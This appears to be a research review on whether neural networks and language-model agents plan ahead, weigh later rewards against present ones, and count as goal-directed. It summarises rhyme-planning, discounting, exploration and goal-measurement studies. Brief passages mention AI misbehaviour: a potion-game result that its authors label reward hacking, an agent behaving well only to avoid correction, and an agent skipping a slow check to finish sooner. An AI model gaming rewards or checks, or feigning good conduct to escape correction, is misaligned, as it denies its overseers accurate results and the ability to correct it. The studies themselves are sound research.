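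Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning a word requires an internal representation that causes the model to write the word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas". This helps it write "Austin", but it would have written "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning.

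Researchers tested five versions of the open model Qwen-3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest versions always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the activations for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the failures. This is backward planning, but the planned word is only two tokens ahead.

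Hanna and Ameisen found mostly little evidence of planning for rhymes. When they changed the activations for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new sound in up to about 40 per cent of cases. But the words in between did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Qwen-3 seemed to begin the second line with little planning and then look back for the rhyming sound near the end.

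Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen-3. They changed the activations at a single position at the end of the first line to steer the model towards a different rhyme. They then removed the last word of the second line the model wrote and asked the model to complete that line without seeing the first. The model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the preceding words must have prepared for the rhyme. Steered lines did about as well on this test as ordinary ones.

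The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model as it produced the last word, so it could produce a rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Removing the first line is a more sensitive test, but it would also detect preparation that starts only a word or two before the rhyme. In the one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the parts that carry the rhyme mostly affected words towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found that larger versions of Qwen-3 sometimes prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies are compatible with models that represent the rhyme sound from the start of the line but usually prepare for it only near the end.

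*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probe results can easily overstate how much a model plans. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before it appeared. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but it had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes had predicted the rhyming word in those models too.

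Those two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. That is weak evidence of planning, because a model needs that word to find a rhyme even if it doesn't choose one until it has to write it. In Gemma, the information moves to the line break, and five small components of the network account for most of the transfer. Gemma must use what it has stored there, but it could be storing a sound to match later without comparing the lines it might write.

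None of these experiments shows a language model choosing a worse word now to get a better one later. If "accountant" is coming, "an" is the correct next word, so anticipating "accountant" helps even a model trained only to predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen add that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to prepare well, because when it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway. They expect more pressure from reinforcement learning in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes. The open models in these studies had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the most capable systems now in use, which can also write out their plans before answering.

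### How to test for a comparison

The Sokoban agent is the only one of these networks in which researchers have traced how one course of action is chosen over another. For Leela and the language models, the evidence shows that representations of a future move or word influence the present choice. Erasing more of these representations would not settle whether the network compares outcomes, because a stored rule that relies on them would also fail once they were erased.

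A better test would change both options. In the field at γ = 0.9, a planner stops planting when the harvest falls below about 1.44. If researchers raise the reward for gathering from 1 to 1.2, the planner should stop at about 1.67. If a network merely links "harvest" to planting, its threshold should not move when gathering improves. Researchers could make these changes directly in the activations for the two outcomes, without giving the network new inputs or training it further.

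As in the devaluation test, a stored rule could already contain the right thresholds, so the researchers would also need to vary things that stayed fixed in training, such as the number of steps before the first harvest. A network can also pass the test for one kind of change and fail it for another. The Sokoban agent should abandon a route when an obstacle appears on it, but its channel numbers don't reflect the penalty for each step, so increasing that penalty in its activations would probably not make it prefer a shorter route.

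The test also requires knowing where a network represents each option. In Sokoban and chess, the activations match squares on a board, so researchers know where to look. A language model has no such board, so to run the test on the carrot couplet, researchers would have to find what the model represents about the line ending in "rabbit" and the line ending in "habit", make one line less suitable without changing the rhyming word, and see whether the model switches to the other.

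## Whether language-model agents give up present gains for later ones

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions. Researchers can test whether such an agent gives up a present gain for a larger later one by offering it less now or more later and recording which it takes. They do not need to know how the agent represents its options. Some tests use imaginary sums of money, and others use games in which a good final score requires giving something up early.

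### Two meanings of "horizon"

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's "time horizon" as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

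This measures what a system can finish, and we cannot infer a discount factor from it. An agent that counts only the next reward could complete a very long task if someone rewarded each useful step, as the overseer does in MONA. An agent could also fail at a ten-minute task because it cannot read the file it needs, even if it counts rewards a thousand steps away.

*The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes longer tasks when engineers improve its harness, the software that runs its tools, keeps its notes and handles errors. A better harness can therefore raise METR's figure without changing how the model weighs present losses against later gains. Long tasks often include early work whose benefit comes later, such as writing tests before a program. But an agent may write the tests only because the programmers in its training text did, in which case it is following a stored rule.

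### Money now or more money later

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to choose for a user between 100 dollars immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The larger sum varied in small steps, for example from 101 to 120 dollars for the one-year delay. Each model answered each of the 240 offers 20 times, making 4,800 choices per model. The researchers reversed the order of the options in half of these choices, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

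They then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. At a rate of 5 per cent, 100 dollars now is worth about the same as 105 dollars in a year, so a higher rate means less patience. Across all four delays, the rates ran from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.89. The table gives the rates for five of the models at each delay.

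| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

An agent with a constant discount factor would have the same rate in every column, and GPT-5 comes close. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview falls as the delay grows, a pattern that can produce preference reversals. However, its high one-month rate corresponds to only about 2 dollars in compensation for waiting a month.

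Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be taking the inconvenience of waiting into account. Suppose a model discounts at 9 per cent a year whatever the delay, but also requires an extra dollar for having to wait. Its implied rate is then about 21 per cent for one month and 9.1 per cent for five years. A small fixed amount can therefore produce much of the pattern without any change in the discount factor. In one of its 20 answers to the offer of 105 dollars in a month, Gemini took the 100 dollars and cited, among other reasons, the effort of keeping track of a later payment.

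The models could also apply a user's interest rate instead of their own. When the prompt gave a rate from 1 to 20 per cent, each of the 15 models in this check made the matching choice at least 94 per cent of the time on average. Adding a name for the user had almost no effect on the models' rates. These models seem to have a fairly stable default rate, which they replace when the prompt specifies another.

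Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tried to shift such choices with vaguer instructions. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first choice in which the model would wait. From this number they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then compared each model's answers when told to be "future-oriented" with its answers when told to be "present-oriented".

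Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came near the largest possible difference of 0.33. GPT-4o's answers moved in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave identical answers in every trial. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also favoured earlier payments when the prompt described a national disaster and later payments when it gave them the role of finance minister. No model's answers varied with the country in the prompt.

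The answer format probably explains part of this result. The prompt told the models to return only a number, and the two that responded well reason before they answer. The others had to reply without working anything out. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, where the prompt asked the model to think the decision through, the same version of GPT-4o that failed here applied the user's interest rate with 98 per cent accuracy. The failures are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4o cannot give weight to later gains when told to.

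*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models make more consistent choices when they reason first. But it lists a "limited representation of monetary depreciation", the loss of money's value over time, among the ways reasoning models still differ from people. Its detailed preference analyses used Qwen3-4B, which is much smaller than most of the models in EconEvals, so the two results need not conflict.

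Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2025 study and most of those in EconEvals. The last EconEvals data are from January 2026, and the newest models tested were Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### Shifting a model's time preference from inside

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for time preference in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open four-billion-parameter model. They trained probes to tell short-term from long-term preference and copied activations between runs to see which ones changed the model's choice. The methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and one part of layer 24 had an especially large effect. The model's preference became easy to read in the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

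The researchers then calculated a direction in the activations that separates long-term from short-term choices. Adding this direction while the model answered made long-term choices more likely, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect was strongest at layer 22, where adding the direction multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 77 per cent. When the model wrote freely, it wrote about strategy if the direction was added and about urgent problems if it was subtracted. The quality of the text fell at still higher strengths.

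The probes worked best at layer 26, with 99.2 per cent accuracy, but changing the activations there had little effect on choices. As with the rhyme experiments, the model doesn't necessarily use a preference where researchers can best read it. The region isn't reserved for time preference, because researchers could use another probe on many of the same layers to judge how reliable a chain of reasoning had been.

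Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists use with people. The usual scoring calculates the present value of a future sum by dividing it by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. People had a k of about 0.013, and the models stayed below 0.005. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to a typical person and at least $87 to the models. Asking for written reasoning made the four-billion-parameter model less patient but made a related eight-billion-parameter model more patient, so these figures depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

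In a further test, Qwen3-4B had to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could meet it, but the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Raising the ten-year sum from 100,000 to 500,000 dollars made almost no difference.

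This is close to a devaluation test, since the deadline makes the later sum worthless. Qwen3-4B failed it, which suggests that the preference the researchers had learned to shift was not part of a process that properly compares outcomes. Of the 29 other models given the same test, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. Qwen3-4B's failure is therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models behave. The researchers looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B only.

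### What the answers are evidence of

In EconEvals, the money belongs to an imaginary user. The model neither gains nor loses anything, so its answer is closer to financial advice than to giving up a gain of its own.

Good financial advice from a model is also weak evidence that the model is patient. If a user can save at 5 per cent, they should take 100 dollars now over 104 in a year, even if they care about next year as much as today, because they can save the 100 and have 105. If they can also borrow at 5 per cent, they should choose 106 dollars in a year over 100 now, even if they want to spend the money at once. In both cases the correct choice depends on the interest rate and not on the user's discount factor. Many of the rates in EconEvals are near 5 per cent, and a model could have arrived at them by comparing each offer with a savings account.

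In one prompt, Mazyaki and colleagues told the model to forget that it was an AI model and answer as a human being. A model that then chooses the earlier payment may be predicting what a person would say. It may also do this without such a prompt, because models learn from text in which people discuss savings, loans and psychology experiments.

These experiments show that many models can compare sums of money paid at different times, and that a prompt can set how much they value earlier and later payments. But they don't show which outcomes influence a model's choices when it is doing a task itself. A model that always advises users to wait might still skip a slow check to finish a job sooner. To test this, researchers need tasks in which the agent has to give something up early and its later results depend on whether it does.

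### Exploration and investment

In bandit problems, an agent usually has to give up a payment from a familiar slot machine to learn whether an unfamiliar one pays better. Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on these problems in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). The models soon settled on a machine that had paid well early on and left many others untried. They could often describe a sound method of exploring, but then chose the machine with the best results so far. Training them by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more.

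A γ of 0 would produce greedy choices of this kind, but they can have other causes. A task in EconEvals helps to separate these causes. An agent has 100 attempts to find the best set of supplies within a budget, without knowing at first how useful each product is. The score depends on the best plan it submits, so a bad attempt uses up one of the 100 but doesn't lower the score, and even an agent unwilling to accept losses could explore.

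Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless kept submitting plans it had already tried. At the easiest level, only 27 per cent of its plans were new. Fish and colleagues suspected that it had misunderstood the task, so they told it how many attempts it had and that only the best would count. This did not reliably increase exploration, so a short horizon probably doesn't explain the repetition. Some of the greedy behaviour in bandit games may also come from difficulty using a long record of past results.

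Newer models explored more. OpenAI's o3-mini tried fewer different plans than o4-mini, which tried fewer than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. At the hardest level, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 out of 100, while GPT-4o had scored 9. However, more exploration did not consistently go with higher scores, and the reasoning models were also better at fitting purchases into the budget. The task differed from the one Schmied and colleagues used, but these results make it risky to extend their finding from Gemma 2 to current systems.

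A pricing task in the same set comes closer to requiring a real sacrifice. The agent sets prices for 100 periods and its score depends on the profit it earns, so a price chosen only to learn about demand can immediately reduce profit. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, mainly because it identified how the market was changing and adjusted its prices in advance. But demand keeps shifting, and Fish and colleagues saw no clear way to measure how much profit a model gave up to learn.

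In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In the second edition, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, the business runs for a simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. The agent must pay for stock before it can sell any, so an agent that considered only today's balance would never order.

Any agent that makes a profit in Vending-Bench has accepted early losses, but it may have done so by following a stored rule common in writing about shops, such as "reorder when stock is low". A poor result is just as hard to interpret. Fish and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the best possible score for Vending-Bench, whereas they can for their own tasks. A low balance could come from impatience, bad prices or losing track of an order, and the final balance doesn't show which.

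Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game with six potions, each with an unknown recipe. On each of 144 turns, players chose a potion and tried to brew it. They were then tested on all six. People succeeded on 40 per cent of turns and 64 per cent of test questions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded on more turns than people but did much worse on the test, because they had mostly repeated a recipe they knew.

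Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which seems too harsh. Nobody had told the players that there would be a test, so learning another recipe had a downside and no promised benefit. The people were curious, or guessed that the knowledge would be useful, but repeating a known recipe was a reasonable way to brew as many potions as possible. The game does show that these models didn't give up easy successes for knowledge that might help later. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, learned nearly every recipe.

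GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, played through the same kind of web page as the human players. It chose the same potion as on the previous turn 84 per cent of the time but succeeded in only 27 per cent of its turns, and it often repeated recipes that had failed. This is worse than greedy play, because a greedy agent has no reason to repeat a recipe that has never worked.

### Leaving a goal that has become inferior

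Molinaro and colleagues also tested whether models abandon a goal when another becomes better. They used a fishing game that earlier researchers had designed for people. A player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible, and in the version for language models each net holds 33 units. Every round offers some amount of crab, octopus and fish. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches loses everything in it. The amounts on offer change gradually from round to round and occasionally jump.

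Suppose a net contains 20 units of crab, and each round now offers 2 units of crab or 8 of fish. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crab takes seven more rounds. Emptying it and starting again with fish takes five, so the player should accept the loss of 20 units. If the net already held 28 units of crab, finishing with crab would take only three rounds, so the player should not switch.

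The researchers measured how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This figure is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one that holds on too long, and negative for one that switches too readily. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Advantage needed to switch | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
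| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it changed its goal in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched goals far too often and filled about half as many nets as people did.

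Looking only one round ahead could produce either mistake. With 20 units of crab in the net, a player who considers only how full the net will be after the next round compares 22 with 8 and stays. A player who considers only the size of the next offer compares 2 with 8 and switches, and would do the same with 28 units in the net. People may also stay because they dislike wasting what they have collected, which is the sunk cost fallacy. The score therefore measures how well a player handles the trade-off, but not how far ahead the player looks.

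GPT-5 played with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it might have done better with more time to calculate. Gemini may have resembled people because its training data included the results of the original experiment, which were public. In the potion study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when the researchers described the potions as acrobatic moves but kept the same rules, so its refusal to switch nets may also depend on the wording. The five models that played the fishing game did not include GPT-5.4 or any other later release from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

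## What it means to call an artificial agent goal-directed

A player who empties a net of crab to start again with fish appears to have a goal. So does a chess program that gives up a piece to reach checkmate, even if it only looks up the move in an endgame table computed long before. Whether both count as goal-directed depends on whether the term describes what an agent does, how it selects its actions, or how well an observer's model fits it.

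### Goals as a way of predicting

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, whatever is happening inside it. Taking this stance means treating the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). For example, an opponent can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and looking for its best move. The opponent could in principle also predict the move by tracing every electrical signal in the computer, which Dennett calls the physical stance, but this would take far longer.

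This explains how people can reasonably attribute goals to animals and to one another without examining anyone's brain. Attributing goals also helps people predict behaviour. An opponent who assumes that a program's goal is to win can predict its moves in positions that have never come up before, and can make the same predictions about another program with completely different code.

The weakness appears when conditions change. Suppose stalemate becomes a win in chess. A search program given the new rules would start looking for stalemates, while the endgame table would go on listing the old moves. Dennett can reply that the intentional stance now predicts the table badly, so the table no longer counts as wanting to win. But before the change, the stance predicted both programs equally well, which gave us no way to tell that they would behave differently under the new rules.

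### Goals as internal mechanisms

On a mechanistic view, an agent has a goal only if it represents outcomes and chooses its actions based on them. This excludes the endgame table but includes the Sokoban network described earlier, at least to the extent that the network drops routes that fail to connect a box to a target. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict what an agent will do when conditions change. It could also show whether an agent behaves well because it values the result or only to avoid correction.

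In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that very different internal processes can pursue the same outcome, so a probe that detects a goal in one system may miss it in another. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the agent; for example, a mouse can search for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also cite research in which brain activity in mice tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

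In one study, researchers tested whether networks store goals in a readable form by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. A probe used to identify each network's task from its weights did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the mechanistic view, because these networks only sorted points into two groups and never chose between courses of action. In the Sokoban network, researchers could read routes from the activations and redirect the agent by changing those activations.

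### Goals as the fit of a model

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property. In their view, measuring it shows how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well. A mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by changing the maze, but there is always a finer distinction to test.

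Goal-directedness is harder to measure when there is a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the other mouse expects the first to do, and so on. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so researchers usually assume that no other agent influences the one they are measuring. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore recommend watching how agents behave together in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to them.

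The result depends on the model, but this does not make it arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on the choice of reference frame, and two people who choose the same frame will agree on the speed. Similarly, observers who agree on a list of possible goals and a standard of fit can agree on which goal fits best, though they have to report the list along with the answer.

### Why every agent is optimal for something

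All of these views need a way to rule out goals that fit an agent's behaviour too easily. For example, if an agent always gathers in the empty field, each of the following explanations makes its behaviour optimal.

| Possible explanation | Rewards | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| It wants food but is impatient | The original ones | Below 0.8 |
| It values gathering for its own sake | 1 for gathering, 0 for anything else | Any |
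| It likes an empty field | 1 for each step that leaves the field empty | Any |
| It is indifferent | 0 for everything | Any |

The recipe in the second row works for any fixed policy with one action per situation. It gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for everything else. For an agent that behaves erratically, the observer can assign the highest utility to the exact history that occurred. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) discusses a creature that only twitches and has a utility of 1 as long as it does whatever it in fact does.

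Coherence arguments conclude that a rational agent should have consistent preferences, which a utility function can represent. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. If it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, it will pay a penny for each swap until it holds the fruit it started with. Some researchers inferred from these arguments that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the researcher Rohin Shah objects that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence arguments do not exclude any behaviour, including behaviour without a goal.

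Grace replies that these arguments still imply a pressure towards goals. An agent that partly cares about outcomes does worse by its own standards when its choices conflict, so it gains by removing the conflicts. Training that rewards results would also discourage an agent from giving up resources only to end up where it started. Both replies are plausible, but the first assumes an agent that cares about outcomes, and the second assumes a process that selects for them. Shah's objection still holds against attempts to derive goals from consistency alone.

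The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Reward shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy, so many less trivial rewards can fit equally well.

New situations can distinguish between some of these explanations. Suppose someone plants the field and gives the always-gatherer a free way to clear it. An impatient agent that wants food will keep harvesting, because 2 is better than nothing, while one that likes an empty field will clear it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the agent must see everything, act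 optimally and generalise perfectly, which a language model is unlikely to do.

### Requiring a goal to be simpler than the behaviour

The usual reply to Shah's argument is that a goal must be simpler than a list of the behaviour it explains. "It values gathering for its own sake" is no shorter than "it gathers", so that goal adds nothing to the description of the behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues apply this idea to three of Dennett's examples. Someone who claims that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws do directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without the search program. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights,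 while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so by this standard a purely reactive system can have a goal.

They turn the comparison into a probability. A device description gives a system's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. If the observer considers both equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

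where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged by their weights, give to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

In the version that Orseau and colleagues used for their experiments, the device description learns separately what the system does in each situation. The agent description assumes that the system takes the best action for its goal at a fixed but unknown rate. If an observer considers four possible goals, each of which clearly favours either gathering or planting, and watches the system gather ten times in the same empty field, the probability of these actions is 1/11 under both the agent description (A) and the device description (D). The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at one half.

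Suppose the agent visits ten different fields, with different costs and harvests, and each time takes the action that is best for one of the four goals. Under the device description, the choice in one field doesn't help predict the choice in another, so D is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Under the right goal, the behaviour has a probability of 1/11, and that goal has a quarter of the weight, so A is at least 1/44. The probability that the system is an agent is now at least about 96 per cent, because a single goal accounts for all ten choices.

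The result depends on which descriptions the observer includes. An agent that gathered in all ten fields would score just as highly if one of the four goals were gathering for its own sake. Adding "always gather, whatever the field" to the devices would remove this advantage.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. The device rules used only the last move and what was in front of the triangle, but this still allowed about 10¹⁴ rules, including one that follows the walls. Some trajectories fitted a device better, while others fitted an agent better. The method could also recognise an agent that changed its goal, as long as the changes were rare.

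They discuss a more general version that gives shorter computer programs more weight, and another that also penalises programs for running time. They acknowledge a flaw in the second. If devices are penalised for computing time but agents are not penalised for calculating the best action, everything may look like an agent. They suggest lowering the weight of every goal to compensate. This is reasonable, but it supports Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the answer depends partly on the observer.

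### Testing whether an agent adapts

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test that defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This is close to the devaluation test, but it covers any change in what actions lead to.

If the wild food becomes poisonous, so that gathering gives a reward of −5, a planner with γ = 0 switches to planting. It therefore counts as an agent under the test despite its short horizon. A system that follows the rule "gather" keeps gathering and fails the test.

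The observer still has to specify what counts as part of the system. A stored policy will not adapt to the change by itself, but engineers might retrain it. The policy would still fail the test on its own, but the system made up of the policy and its training process would pass.

### Measuring how closely behaviour follows a goal

Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In their definition, which Rajcic and Søgaard discuss at length, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the assumption of optimising this function predicts it. To allow for imperfect agents, the measure considers the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success, which is why it is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It then takes the level that predicts the agent's choices best and compares the prediction with blind guessing. For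 a single decision with n options, the score is

max over β of E[log₂ p_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

where β determines how strongly the predicted agent favours better actions, p_β(a) is the probability it gives to action a, and E averages over the agent's actual choices.

Measured against the goal of getting the most food at the next step, an agent that always gathers scores 1 bit, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. An agent that gathers nine times in ten scores about 0.53 bits, and one that chooses by coin toss scores 0.

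MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. A mouse in a maze without cheese therefore scores 0 for seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every way of moving is equally directed towards cheese. This seems a minor problem, since the score correctly shows that the maze provides no evidence either way. A more serious problem is that the measure does not distinguish an agent that tries hard and fails from one that does not try.

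### Comparing samples of policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy's goal-directedness without specifying a single goal. The score is the probability that the policy is a good one for a randomly chosen reward function, divided by the probability of getting that policy by picking one at random.

Suppose there are two rooms, and at each step an agent can stay where it is or move to the other room. Its reward depends only on which room it is in after the step. Unless both rooms give the same reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there.

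| Policy | Chance if picked at random | Chance of being best for a random reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to room 2 and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay in the starting room | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Change rooms at every step | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

This is a fairly good answer to the argument that any behaviour is optimal for some reward. Nearly all policies are optimal for some reward if rewards can depend on every detail, but some are optimal for many more rewards than others. The answer again depends on which rewards are allowed. If rewards could depend on the move as well as the room, a reward for moving would make constant movement optimal, and the last policy would no longer score 0.

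Xu and Rivera also compare ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero almost everywhere. They argue that policies suited to sparse rewards should be far-sighted, because an agent may have to pass through many unrewarded states to reach the one that gives a reward, and that a myopic policy should therefore score low. This builds a long horizon into the definition of goal-directedness. A planner with γ = 0 would score poorly even though it compares outcomes at every step, while a stored table that leads to a distant reward would score well.

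Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish good policies from random ones in randomly generated worlds with ten states. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, followed by how many other states it could reach. They then trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on either every token of worked maths problems or one random token from each. A classifier could identify from the activations how sparse the training had been, even for models trained on different problems. But predicting one token in a text is no more far-sighted than predicting all of them. The experiment shows that sparse training leaves detectable traces but provides little evidence that these traces are goals.

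### Correcting for ability

A poor result can come from lack of skill instead of lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and abilities towards a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result)/(best result within its ability − random result)

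In one task, a model measures some blocks and builds a tower from the two it believes are tallest. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement is slightly wrong, so repeated measurements help. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose that, with five blocks, a model measures well enough on its own to reach 17 centimetres but builds towers of 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured less accurately, and could reach only 16 centimetres, would score 1 for building the same towers.

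The score always refers to a particular goal and horizon. If the goal is the most food at the next step, the always-gatherer scores 1. If the observer instead specifies the most food in ten steps, and the agent could plan for it, the same always-gatherer scores about −4. Over ten steps, gathering yields 10 and planting at once yields 15, while an agent that chooses at random averages about 14 because it soon plants by accident.

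Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved the results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

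The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the models and not just of one task. The score rests on the assumption that a model does its best on the small tasks used to estimate its ability. It also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following a tendency to keep its answers short, which developers often encourage in training, so a low score can reflect competing aims rather than a lack of aims. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

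### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* tests the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, and studies its internal activity. The model was given the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square by moving one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no detectable difference.

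In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the useless key. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another test, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in about two-thirds of runs.

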